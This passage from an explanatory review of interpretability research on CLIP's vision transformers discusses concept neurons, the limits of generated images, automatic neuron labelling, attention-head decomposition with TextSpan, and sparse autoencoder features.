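| "Before and after" or "step-by-step" (layer 5) | Sharp boundaries | Paired images of an airport; the stages of taking an iPod apart | A straight border between pictures |
| "From above" | A scene from a high vantage point | Other scenes from high up | Many small details and little sky |
| Many of the same object | A crowd of people | Repeated objects of other kinds | A repeating texture |
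| Morbidity (layer 10) | Skulls and tombstones | Bloody weapons, zombies, skeletons | Horror props and costumes |
| Music (layer 10) | A disco ball | Boomboxes, speakers, a record player, a performer | Round parts, such as speaker cones and records |

The generated image for the many-objects neuron would suggest a neuron for people if viewed alone, so the photographs are also necessary. The morbidity and music neurons are the most convincing, because no obvious shape or colour connects a zombie with a tombstone, or a performer with a boombox. But a neuron for horror films would respond to most of the same pictures as a neuron for death. Pictures of a sunny war cemetery or a funeral with white flowers would help to distinguish the two.

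The "before and after" neuron has the weakest support. Ghiasi and colleagues themselves note that what the generated image and the photographs share is sharp boundaries. To find out whether the neuron responds to the sequence or just to the border, one could vary the two separately:

| Test image | Response of a sequence neuron | Response of a border neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after pair with a sharp border | Strong | Strong |
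| Two unrelated photographs with the same border | Weak | Strong |
| Before-and-after pair that fades from one picture into the other | Strong | Weak |
| One ordinary photograph | Weak | Weak |

The published examples are all of the first type, for which both explanations predict the same response. The unrelated photographs should also match in colour, because the two halves of a before-and-after pair usually do. It would be quicker to check the neuron's activation map. A border neuron should respond mainly in the patches along the border, while a sequence neuron could respond across both pictures.

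Ghiasi and colleagues also picked the five neurons by hand and did not count how many of a model's 36,864 feed-forward neurons respond to viewpoints or themes, either in CLIP or in the classifiers. The missing count matters most for their claim that the classifiers lack such features. If 37 of a classifier's neurons (0.1%) responded to themes, someone who looked at 300 random neurons would have about a $0.999^{300}\approx 74\%$ chance of missing them all.

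They also did not change any neuron's activation to test its effect. If the "from above" neuron does what its label suggests, fixing it at its average value should make CLIP worse at distinguishing between "the harbour from above" and "the harbour at low tide", but not between harbours and birthday cakes.

Even a careful count could not separate the effect of captions from that of CLIP's larger training set. A fairer experiment would be to train two identical transformers on the same images, one with captions and one with class labels. People would then sort a random sample of neurons from both without knowing which model each came from, and test every apparent concept neuron on images that look similar but don't show the concept.

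### Whether generated images can be trusted

A generated image could mislead even if the researchers chose their neurons fairly. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed this in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) by deliberately building networks that produce misleading images. They added a small circuit to Inception v1 that detects whether the input is a photograph or an image under optimisation. In one example, a neuron responds to feathers in photographs, but activation maximisation produces a doughnut. They scrambled the generated images for the whole last layer this way, and the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

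The trick works because a generated image can take a different route through the network than a photograph does. Nobody has suggested that CLIP contains such a circuit, but the routes could also differ in an ordinary network. To check, Geirhos and colleagues generated images for the last layer of an unmodified Inception v1, where each neuron stands for a known class. They compared the activations from each generated image with those from photographs of the same class. Through the first two thirds of the network, a generated cat image, for example, was hardly more similar to cat photographs than photographs of other classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

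They also proved a limit on how well a neuron's activations can be predicted from its most and least exciting images alone. Suppose the activation ranges from 0 to 1, and we know which image gives 1 and which gives 0. If we predict 0.5 for every other image, we will never be wrong by more than 0.5. No other prediction rule can guarantee a smaller error, because there is always another network with the same two extreme images for which the rule is wrong by at least 0.5 on some image. This is a worst case, and the neurons of trained networks may be much more predictable. But it means that any confidence in a generated image has to rest on further knowledge of the network.

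Geirhos and colleagues recommend using generated images to find hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always together with real photographs. Ghiasi and colleagues did use photographs, but mostly did not go on to test their hypotheses. Geirhos and colleagues experimented on convolutional classifiers, so it is unknown how well images generated for CLIP's transformers would pass the same check.

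Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) raise a more specific objection to the method for transformers in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They decided against using it in a large study with human participants. They argue that the added noise is strong enough to turn the optimisation into a random search, and they found that the images became unintelligible when they reduced or removed the noise. An image found by random search can still excite the neuron, but so can many other images, and the noise influences which one the search finds.

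Later methods try to produce readable images in a more principled way. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine stripes, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) found that an older method, applied to a vision transformer, made the fine patterns much stronger than they are in photographs. The paper's method, MACO, fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet and optimises only the phases, which matter most for how people recognise objects. The resulting images are easier to read, but MACO still maximises activation, so the theorem still applies.

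*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until the activations it causes in earlier layers have a similar distribution to those caused by real photographs, rather than using maximisation. For a neuron inside the network, the reference photographs are crops that strongly activate it. Matching the distributions discourages the repetition of one pattern, which is common in older generated images. However, an image built to resemble the neuron's top photographs isn't independent evidence of what the neuron responds to. If those photographs all contain borders, the generated image probably will too.

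### How well people can predict a neuron

If people understand a neuron, they should be able to predict which new images will activate it. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this for nine models, including a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained as CLIP models on 400 million image-caption pairs. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a neuron and nine that activate it only weakly, then decided which of two new photographs activates it more. The study used 84 randomly chosen neurons or channels per model, and 30 people judged each one.

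With real photographs as examples, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. CLIP was no easier to understand than the others, and none of the newer models was easier to understand than Inception v1, the oldest in the study. Generated images helped less than photographs in every model for which the researchers made them, which did not include the transformers.

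The 80% accuracy applies only to the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs come from the extreme ends of the neuron's range. For ResNet-50 and its CLIP version, the researchers also used slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with generated images it fell almost to chance. The distribution of activations had no separate peak at the top, so the extreme images do not seem to form a distinct group. People had learned what activates the neuron most strongly, but not how it behaves in general. The labels "music" and "morbidity" are based on the same kind of extreme examples.

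In both CLIP models, neurons in later layers were clearly easier to understand than those in earlier layers. The trend was much weaker in the same architectures trained on ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that CLIP's larger training set may be the reason, but training on captions could explain the difference equally well.

The task is flawed because people can sometimes answer correctly just by ruling out the photograph that resembles the weakly activating examples. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the nine strongly activating images with uninformative ones from the middle of the neuron's range. People still answered correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. ResNet-50 scored higher than the transformer on the original task (83% to 80%), but it scores lower after these baselines are subtracted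 (23 points to 27).

Colin and colleagues therefore designed two other tasks. In one, people click where in a new image they expect a feature to respond. A score of 50 corresponds to a spot with average activation and 100 to the strongest. In the other, people describe the feature in their own words, and the researchers measure how similar different people's descriptions are. The features were directions found with sparse autoencoders in each model's final representation, rather than single neurons. These are the median results for the five models of the same size:

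| Model | Trained with | Pointing score | Agreement of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised transformer | Class labels | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 |

Training on captions made no consistent difference. CLIP did about as well as DINOv3, and SigLIP did about as well as DINOv2. The supervised transformer did best on both tasks.

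The pointing score may be unfair to conceptual features. Across the six models in the study, it closely tracked how concentrated the features' responses were within the image (a rank correlation of 0.91). A feature for viewpoint or mood may depend on the whole scene, so there is no particular place to click. This problem affects the agreement scores less directly, if at all, and both caption-trained models scored below the supervised one on those too. This suggests that people had trouble agreeing on what any conceptual features produced by captions were.

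### Labelling neurons automatically

Human studies cover only a small part of a network. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, replaced the human labeller with a CLIP model, which can label all the neurons in five layers of a ResNet-50 in about four minutes. The method has three steps:

1. CLIP computes how well each word in a list, usually the 20,000 most common English words, matches each image in a large collection.
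2. The network under study processes the same images, and the researchers record each neuron's activation.
3. Each neuron gets the word that best matches the images that activate it most.

A very general word would match almost any set of images, so the score in the last step corrects for this. In its simplest form, the score of word $t$ for neuron $k$ is

$$\log p(t\mid B_k)-\lambda\log p(t)$$

Here $B_k$ is the set of images that activate the neuron most, $p(t\mid B_k)$ is the probability that the word $t$ fits all of them, and $p(t)$ is the average of this probability over all neurons in the layer. Suppose a neuron's top three images show a speaker, a record player and a singer, and CLIP gives "music" probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, with a product of 0.012. "Black" gets 0.3 for each image, so its product is higher, at 0.027. But if "black" averages 0.02 across the layer and "music"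 only 0.001, then with $\lambda=1$ "black" scores $\ln(0.027/0.02)\approx0.3$ and "music" scores $\ln(0.012/0.001)\approx2.5$, so the label is "music". The usual version uses the top 100 images and gives slightly less weight to lower-ranked ones.

In the last layer of a classifier, where the right answer is known, the method picked the correct one of 1,000 class names for 95% of neurons. In hidden layers, two evaluators judged that about 65.5% of the labels fit the neuron's top ten images. Crowd workers rated the labels 3.57 out of 5 on average, though they also gave random words 2.61.

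CLIP-Dissect's mistakes tend to make a neuron look more conceptual than it is. It labelled a stripe-detecting neuron "zebra" and one that probably detects blue "underwater". It also labelled a first-layer neuron in a ResNet-152 "music", though human annotators could not find a clear description for it. Its labels fit the top 0.1% of images by activation quite well, but images from the top 1% and 5% were often only loosely related to them, especially for higher-level concepts.

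Using CLIP to label its own neurons can also confuse what a neuron detects with how it affects the image embedding. For example, a late neuron might respond to red stage lights and push the embedding towards the word "concert". The images that excite it would then match "concert" partly because the neuron is active, so CLIP-Dissect would probably assign that label, even though a red-lit kitchen might excite the neuron just as much. Even if a different CLIP model does the labelling, both models have learned from web captions and may share the same mistaken associations. Labels from people, or from a model with different training, would be a useful check.

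### From colours to activities

In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) used CLIP-Dissect to compare all 12 layers of four Base-size vision transformers: CLIP, DINOv2, a masked autoencoder and a classifier trained with labels. They used about 113,000 images and the same 20,000 words. In each layer, they kept only the neurons whose labels scored above that layer's average, which left about 310 to 330 of 768. They then used chatbots to help sort the labels into categories.

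All four models followed roughly the same progression. Colours dominated the first layers, textures and materials were common in the middle, and objects, animals and plants dominated the late layers. Early layers had fewer than 100 different labels, and late layers had about twice as many. In early layers, many neurons often shared a label, such as the 19 neurons labelled "green" in the classifier's first layer. Convolutional networks show a similar progression, which their small filters favour, but nothing in a transformer's design forces it to begin with colours.

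Ghiasi and colleagues saw the same progression in their generated images, from edges and textures to parts and whole objects. They found the music and morbidity neurons in layer 10, which fits this progression. The "before and after" neuron is in layer 5, in a part of the network where textures are common, so the border explanation is a little more plausible.

The models differed most clearly in how many neurons were labelled with activities, such as golf, fishing and cooking. In CLIP's late layers, about 25% of the labelled neurons were in this category, a much larger share than in the other models. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that this is because captions often mention what people are doing. This agrees with zero-shot CLIP's strong results on videos of human actions. But a neuron labelled "golf" may simply detect smooth grass, and CLIP is also the model for which the labelling is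 circular. If the circularity raised scores in general, CLIP's labels should have scored highest, but the average score was about 0.17 for CLIP, the classifier and the masked autoencoder, and 0.21 for DINOv2. This makes a large overall bias less likely but does not rule out one that favours activity words.

Labels in the "abstract" category, such as "habit" and "adorable", made up less than 5% of the total in every layer of every model. This doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that captions produce many abstract features, because the method could easily have missed them. Its list of labels contains only single words, not phrases such as "from above" or "before and after", and a word like "music" could reasonably be put in more than one category. Dorszewski and colleagues also examined the 768 *outputs* of each feed-forward layer, whereas Ghiasi and colleagues got their readable images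 from the 3,072 neurons inside it. The rotation argument applies to the outputs, so an individual output need not have a meaning of its own.

Dorszewski and colleagues also retrained three of the transformers on narrower tasks, which shows more directly how training shapes these features. After training on 200 species of birds, CLIP had many more neurons in its late layers labelled for animals and plants, while DINOv2 and the classifier barely changed. Training on microscope images of blood cells increased the share of neurons labelled for colours and textures, on average across the three models, and reduced the shares for objects and activities. Differences in architecture cannot explain these shifts, because each model is compared with itself before retraining. But the retraining changed both the images and the task, so it is unclear which was responsible.

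## What individual attention heads contribute

The labels on CLIP's neurons describe which images activate them, but not how those neurons change the final embedding. This effect is easier to study for attention heads, because their outputs add up in the embedding. Gandelsman and colleagues split this sum into its parts and described them with sentences.

### The embedding as a sum

The final projection $P$ is linear, so one can apply it separately to everything that the layers add to the class token:

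$$\mathrm{embedding}=P z_0^{0}+\sum_{l}P A^{l}+\sum_{l}P F^{l}$$

Here $z_0^{0}$ is the class token before the first layer, and $A^l$ and $F^l$ are what the attention and feed-forward parts of layer $l$ add to it. The attention part is itself a sum over the heads $h$ and over the positions $i$ from which they read:

$$P A^{l}=\sum_{h}\sum_{i}c_{i,l,h},\qquad c_{i,l,h}=\alpha_i^{l,h}\,P\,W^{l,h}z_i^{l-1}$$

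The vector $z_i^{l-1}$ is the input to layer $l$ at position $i$, $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives that position, and $W^{l,h}$ is the head's fixed linear transformation. Many CLIP models also rescale the class token just before $P$. The researchers absorb this step into $P$, using each image's own scale. A Large model with 14-pixel patches has 24 layers of 16 heads, each reading from 257 positions, which makes 98,688 terms.

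Every term is a vector in the space that images share with text, so its dot product with a sentence's embedding measures how much one head's output from one patch raised or lowered the match with that sentence. Adding up a head's terms over all patches gives the head's contribution. Adding up a patch's terms over all heads and layers gives one point of a heatmap showing which parts of the image match the sentence.

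One head's contribution to the description "Photo taken in Paris, France" came from the patches that showed the Eiffel Tower. Heatmaps of these patch contributions labelled 75.2% of pixels correctly when used to separate objects from their backgrounds, compared with 70.3% for the best older method in the comparison. Ghiasi and colleagues found that patches mostly keep their own content until the last layer, which is probably why this works.

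### Which layers contribute directly

To find out which terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced some of them with their average over many images and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. This is called mean-ablation. An average term shifts every embedding in the same way, so the ablation removes only what distinguishes one image from another. These are the results of averaging out all the feed-forward terms at once, in models trained on about two billion image-text pairs:

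| Model | Full accuracy | Without feed-forward terms |
|---|---|---|
| Base, 16-pixel patches | 70.22% | 67.04% |
| Large, 14-pixel patches | 75.25% | 74.12% |
| Huge, 14-pixel patches | 77.95% | 76.30% |

Averaging out the early attention layers also had little effect on accuracy as long as the last four stayed intact, but averaging out those four as well reduced it drastically. Nearly all the direct effect on the embedding therefore comes from the last four attention layers.

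The ablation changes only the direct contributions of the feed-forward layers and early heads to the final sum. Later layers still receive the full output of those components, so a network without them would do far worse.

The feed-forward terms may also matter more outside ImageNet. In *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) tested a Large model on ten other datasets. Average accuracy was 62% with the attention heads alone, compared with 70% for the full model. On SUN397, a collection of scenes, the figures were 59% and 74%. However, the researchers removed the other terms completely instead of averaging them, which could account for some of the loss.

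### Describing a head with sentences

A head's contribution varies from image to image. TextSpan, the algorithm that Gandelsman and colleagues designed, looks for sentences that account for as much of this variation as possible. It works as follows:

1. Run many images through the model and record the head's contribution to each embedding.
2. Embed a large pool of candidate sentences, and keep only the part of each sentence vector that lies in the space of the head's outputs.
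3. Take the dot product of each sentence with each output, and choose the sentence for which these numbers vary most across the images.
4. Remove the chosen direction from all the outputs and from all the remaining sentences.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are enough sentences.

Suppose that a head has only two output dimensions and that its contributions to four images, after subtracting their average, are (3, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−3, −1). The pool has three invented sentences:

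| Sentence | Direction | Dot products with the four outputs | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A red image" | (1, 0) | 3, 1, −1, −3 | 5.00 |
| "An image with warm tones" | (0.8, 0.6) | 3.0, 0.2, −0.2, −3.0 | 4.52 |
| "A bright image" | (0, 1) | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1.00 |

TextSpan first chooses "A red image", which accounts for 5 of the total variance of 6. It then sets the first coordinate of every output and text vector to zero. The outputs become (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and "warm tones" shrinks to (0, 0.6). In the second round, "warm tones" has a variance of only 0.36, so TextSpan chooses "A bright image", which has a variance of 1.00. Without the removal step, the second choice would have been "warm tones", which mostly repeats the first. The algorithm doesn't stretch the shortened vectors back to full length, which also makes near-synonyms less likely to be chosen.

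The researchers ran TextSpan on all 64 heads in the last four layers of the Large model, with up to 60 sentences per head. When they kept only the part of each head's output that its 60 sentences could express, and replaced everything else in the model with its average, accuracy was 72.77%, close to the original 75.25%.

This is only weak support for the sentences, because each head of this model has just 64 output dimensions (a width of 1,024 divided among 16 heads), and almost any 60 directions would cover most of that space. Better evidence is that the sentences gave higher accuracy than either random directions or single common words at every set size from 10 to 60.

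### Heads with and without a clear role

Some of the 64 heads have top sentences that clearly belong together. Others don't:

| Apparent role | Layer and head | Some of the top five sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 23, 10 | "Image with six subjects"; "An image of the number 3" |
| Location | 21, 11 | Photos taken in the Arizona desert, Cyprus and Seoul |
| Letters | 22, 8 | Photos with the letters V, F and D |
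| Colour | 22, 11 | "A charcoal gray color"; "Sepia-toned photograph" |
| Shape | 22, 1 | "A semicircular arch"; "An isosceles triangle" |
| Texture | 22, 0 | Pointillist artwork; a woven basket design |
| Season | 22, 7 | A winter wonderland; spring blossom; autumn leaves |
| Unclear | 21, 3 | "Precise timekeeping mechanism"; Canadian lakes; a sports challenge |
| Unclear | 21, 6 | Italian pizzerias; a motorsport race; an animal trainer |

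Layer numbers start at 0, so layer 23 is the last. (The paper's main table places the texture head at layer 23, head 12, but its full list has the same sentences at layer 22, head 0.)

The counting head is the most interesting of these for the question of conceptual features, because the sentences assigned to it describe both groups of people and written numerals. But sentences about numbers probably have similar text embeddings, so a head that responds only to digits could also be assigned a sentence about six people.

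Some evidence supports each half of the label. In one example, Gandelsman and colleagues used only a counting head to search for the images most similar to a given picture, and found other pictures with two objects. Basile and colleagues found that head 10 of layer 23 stands out on two digit datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of photographed house numbers. Neither test used lookalikes, such as a picture with the same layout but a different number of objects.

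Basile and colleagues also tested whether specialised heads do better on their own. They kept only 5% of the Large model's heads, about 19 of 384, and removed everything else. Accuracy on handwritten digits rose from 54% to between 74% and 85%, depending on how they chose the heads. With random heads, it was 25%. So the model already had information about digits that its other components partly obscured. Digits were an unusually good case, however. The average over ten datasets rose only from 70% to between 71% and 73%. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) similarly improved CLIP by switching off heads that hurt its performance.

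### Where the descriptions can mislead

TextSpan can only describe a head with sentences from its pool of 3,498, which ChatGPT wrote. After seeing patterns such as colours and letters in early results, the researchers asked ChatGPT for more sentences of those kinds, so the pool had many that suited a head for letters. A head for an equally clear property that nobody thought of would get a list of poor matches and look incoherent.

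Gandelsman and colleagues list this as one of three possible reasons for the unclear heads. The others are that some heads have no coherent role and that some have a coherent role only in combination with other heads. We can't tell from the sentence lists alone which reason applies.

A tidy list may also describe only a small part of what a head does. Basile and colleagues found that the first principal component of a head's outputs, the direction along which they vary most, accounts for about half of the variance in early layers but only about 10% in late ones. No sentence can account for more variance than this component, so the five sentences in a published list cover at most about half of the variance in a typical late head, and the rest could concern something else.

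Basile and colleagues also chose sentences for each head's first component alone and compared them with the sentences TextSpan chose. The two lists were nearly identical for the letter head, so its role is concentrated in one direction. The lists differed considerably for other heads, which suggests that their roles are spread over several directions.

TextSpan closely resembles orthogonal matching pursuit, an older signal-processing method that has also been used to analyze attention heads. *Head Pursuit* (2025) applies the same idea to generative models.

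The method also makes it hard to compare CLIP with models trained without captions, because only CLIP's heads write into a space that also represents sentences. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) addresses this by fitting a mapping from another model's space to CLIP's. Any label for a DINO head then depends on the quality of that mapping. The geometry of a head's outputs can be studied without text labels. Basile and colleagues found that in CLIP, DINOv2 and a transformer trained on class labels, a head's outputs vary in far fewer ways than their dimensions allow. This pattern evidently doesn't require training on captions, but it doesn't show whether heads in the different models respond to the same properties.

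### Comparing CLIP models

In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how distinct the roles of attention heads are in different CLIP models. They ran TextSpan on the last four layers of six models, then had ChatGPT give each head a one-word label, using five hand-labelled heads as examples. The entanglement score is how often, on average, heads share a label, so a lower score means more distinct roles. The association score is the share of heads for which at least three of the five TextSpan sentences fit the label.

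A year later, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, counted the fitting sentences again for the same six models. Three chatbots now did the judging, and a sentence counted only if all three agreed. The fourth column below adds up their figures for three, four and five fitting sentences, so that it is comparable with the third:

| Model and training data | Entanglement (2024) | At least 3 of 5 fit (2024) | At least 3 of 5 fit (2025) | All 5 fit (2025) |
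|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 32-pixel, OpenAI | 0.437 | 44% | 75% | 17% |
| Base, 32-pixel, DataComp | 0.520 | 15% | 63% | 23% |
| Base, 16-pixel, OpenAI | 0.500 | 35% | 79% | 21% |
| Base, 16-pixel, LAION | 0.541 | 17% | 77% | 27% |
| Large, OpenAI | 0.359 | 45% | 66% | 25% |
| Large, LAION | 0.343 | 56% | 84% | 33% |

The 2024 study concludes that larger models are easier to interpret. The entanglement scores support this, since both Large models score clearly lower than all four Base models. The counts of fitting sentences give much weaker support. OpenAI's Large model was barely ahead of its 32-pixel Base model in 2024 and behind it in 2025. For the 16-pixel LAION model, the share of heads with a fitting label went from 17% to 77%, although the model had not changed. These numbers depend a lot on who chooses and who judges the labels.

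Some of the labels are too vague to describe a specific role. The 2025 list of heads with five fitting sentences includes "Visual", "Subjects" and "Creative". For the 16-pixel LAION model, 4 of the 13 heads on the list are labelled "Descriptions" or "Descriptive", which would fit almost any sentence. The share of heads with one specific role must therefore be lower than the last column suggests.

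The more specific labels can still be useful. When Madasu and colleagues switched off the heads labelled as location heads in a Base model with 16-pixel patches, its accuracy at recognising the country in a photo fell from 22.8% to 14.1%. Switching off heads with unrelated labels had little effect.

### How neurons act through later heads

If the feed-forward layers have almost no direct effect, it may seem odd that their neurons respond to music or to a view from above. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, resolve this by following each neuron one step further. A neuron writes to the residual stream at many positions, and the heads in later layers carry what it wrote to the class token. For neuron $n$ in layer $l$, the total effect along these routes is

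$$\phi_n^l=\sum_{l'>l}\sum_h\sum_i\big(p_i\,\alpha_i^{l',h}\big)\big(P\,W^{l',h}w_n\big)$$

where $p_i$ is the neuron's activation at position $i$ and $w_n$ is the fixed vector that it writes. If the neuron fires with strength 2 on one patch and a later head gives that patch a weight of 0.3, the head adds 0.6 times the vector $P\,W^{l',h}w_n$ to the embedding. The image determines only the number 0.6. The vector is always the same for a given neuron and head.

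In OpenAI's Base model with 32-pixel patches, the neurons with the largest second-order effects were in layers 8 to 10, just before or among the layers whose heads have the largest direct effects. The music and morbidity neurons that Ghiasi and colleagues found were in layer 10, so they were probably well placed to influence the embedding, unlike the "before and after" neuron in layer 5.

Gandelsman and colleagues also compared two ways of removing the neurons of layer 9. Replacing only the second-order terms with their averages reduced ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%. Replacing the activations themselves with their averages, and letting the rest of the network respond, reduced it only to 52.3%. They attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later parts of the network compensate for a missing component. The 29.6% figure reflects how much information normally passes through the second-order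 terms, while the 52.3% figure is a better guide to how much the model needs these neurons.

Each neuron mattered for few images. Replacing its second-order effect with the average made little difference except on the roughly 2% of images where the effect was largest. The effect also pointed in nearly the same direction across images. Replacing it with a single direction per neuron, scaled for each image, hardly changed the model's accuracy.

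Because that direction lies in the space shared with text, the researchers could describe it as a weighted sum of a few words or sentences. One neuron's top words were "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent", which looks like a winter theme. Another's were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the images on which it had the largest effect showed both cars and boats. Many neurons were polysemantic in this way, so a neuron can have a meaningful effect on the embedding without representing a single concept.

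The pattern was similar in a Large model, but the effects were smaller and spread over more layers. The formula also leaves out how neurons influence other neurons and which positions later heads attend to.

### Reading concepts from the weights

All of these descriptions depend on the images that researchers run through the model. If the collection contains no snow, a winter direction may never show up. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, avoid this by analysing each head's matrix $W$ without any images. Singular value decomposition rewrites the matrix as a list of simple operations, so that for an input vector $x$ the head writes

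$$\sum_{k}\sigma_k\,(x\cdot u_k)\,v_k$$

Each $u_k$ is a direction the head reads, $v_k$ is the direction it writes in response, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the link. If $x\cdot u_k$ is 0.5 and $\sigma_k$ is 2, the head writes $1.0\,v_k$. A head in the Large model has 64 such pairs, so the method gives up to 64 descriptions per head instead of one overall role.

The method describes a written direction by projecting it into the space shared with text and approximating it with a few entries from ConceptNet, a public database of general knowledge. It chooses the entries one at a time, scoring each candidate by how well it matches what the earlier choices left unexplained, plus $\lambda$ times its average similarity to those choices. With $\lambda=0.3$, a candidate with a match of 0.26 and a similarity of 0.6 scores 0.44, so the method chooses it over one with a match of 0.30 and a similarity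 of 0.2, which scores 0.36.

Gentile and colleagues used the same Large model as the original TextSpan study, so we can compare the results:

| Layer and head | Concepts for one direction, from the weights | TextSpan's sentences for the whole head |
|---|---|---|
| 22, 7 | Late December, winterwear, barren trees in winter | The seasons |
| 21, 11 | Ocean beach, surf culture, San Diego | Places around the world |
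| 20, 4 | Two girls, comedy duos, two credit cards | A pair, a trio, five and seven people |

The agreement between the two methods is encouraging because one needs thousands of images and the other needs none. But these are selected examples, and both methods use CLIP's text encoder to supply the words.

The concept lists are coherent partly because the scoring rule gives higher scores to concepts that resemble each other, so a high coherence rating doesn't show that the direction itself has one meaning. Replacing the last layer's directions with their approximations hardly reduced accuracy on several datasets, which is more informative than the coherence rating. The researchers also retrieved the images that best matched each direction, and a vision-language model rated the concepts a better fit for these images than TextSpan's sentences were for theirs. Even 50 concepts approximated some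 directions poorly, perhaps because those directions encode something that has no name.

A head's weights show what it can write, but how often it does so depends on the images and on where the head attends.

The method can also show what further training changes. When Gentile and colleagues retrained CLIP on flowers, pets or birds, the directions that its late heads write barely changed. The small changes mostly related to the new subject, such as "alpine flowers" for the flower dataset. This seems to conflict with what Dorszewski and colleagues found, which was that many more late neurons had animal and plant labels after CLIP was retrained on birds. Both results could be true, because Dorszewski's team examined the feed-forward layers rather than the heads, and a modest change in the weights can change which images activate a neuron most.

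## Features found with sparse autoencoders

Nothing in training forces CLIP to represent a concept in exactly one neuron or attention head, which may be why nobody found a San Francisco neuron. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), the images that most strongly activate each of the network's own units show a mixture of unrelated things, while those for each sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature share one property, such as blond hair, a land or water background, or writing in the picture. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) used a large user study to build a benchmark for how far a unit responds to a single thing.

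### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers train an SAE on the activations of a finished model. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a list $h$, with one number for each entry in a dictionary. Its decoder then adds up the entries in those amounts:

$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+c\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,h+b$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary entries, $b$ starts out as the average activation, and $c$ is a learned offset for each entry. Training minimises

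$$L=\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_j h_j$$

The first term penalises a poor copy of $x$. The second penalises large amounts, which in practice sets most of them to zero.

Take $x=(2.6,\ 0.9,\ 0.1)$, with $b=0$, $\lambda=0.1$ and four invented entries:

| Entry | Direction | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | (1, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Football | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Snow | (0, 0, −1) | −0.1 | 0 |
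| Living room | (−0.8, 0, 0.6) | −2.0 | 0 |

The decoder returns 2.0 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.0 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.6, 0.8, 0). The squared error is 0.02 and the penalty is 0.1 × 3 = 0.30, so the loss is 0.32. A dictionary made of the three axes would reproduce $x$ exactly, but it would need all three entries, in amounts that add up to 3.6, so its loss would be 0.36. Because of the penalty, the loss is lower with the football entry, even though its direction does not run along any single axis.

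Training could reduce the penalty just by making the entries longer and the amounts smaller, so researchers rescale every entry to length one after each step. The penalty also makes the amounts a little too small. Many newer SAEs omit it and keep only the $K$ largest amounts.

The SAE loss favours directions that describe many activations using few dictionary entries for each, without any reference to concepts. The directions it finds depend on the size of the dictionary and on the training images. Most of the SAEs discussed here were trained on ImageNet, where more than 100 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds.

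### Countries and accidents

Some striking conceptual features in CLIP come from an SAE with 24,576 entries, 32 times the 768 dimensions of the Base model's residual stream. Researchers trained it on 100 million image-patch vectors from layer 11 of 12, then looked at the images that activated each feature.

Sparse autoencoder features for Brazil and for Germany respond to landmarks, flags and sport. The German feature fires strongly for the Brandenburg Gate but not for the Belgian flag, which has the same three colours as the German one. A feature for the United States fires for a portrait of George Washington but not for one of King Louis XIV of France. Most work on CLIP's neurons doesn't include such comparisons with lookalikes, but one per feature is still very few. A feature for horizontal stripes would also respond to the German flag and not to the Belgian one, whose stripes are vertical,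 although it would not explain the response to the Brandenburg Gate.

Another feature fires for photographs of car accidents, for crashed planes and for cartoons of crashes. Crumpled metal can't explain the response to cartoons, but vehicles at odd angles might explain all three. A photograph of a car on the back of a tow truck or a cartoon of a car taking a corner on two wheels would help test this, because each shows a vehicle at an odd angle without a crash.

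The top images for a feature also depend on which images were available. An SAE trained on the class token of a Large CLIP model has a feature for Italy. Its top 16 images include a page of Italian writing, a photograph of a dog with a watermark from a website ending in ".it", and several ambulances, which appear because of what ImageNet contains. Someone who saw only the ambulances would have labeled the feature differently.

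The researchers who used the 24,576-entry dictionary tested what its features do by switching some off and recording how a classifier's outputs changed. Their examples include features for blue feathers, sand and cars, which are much easier to check than a feature for a country.

### The search for the same features in DINOv2

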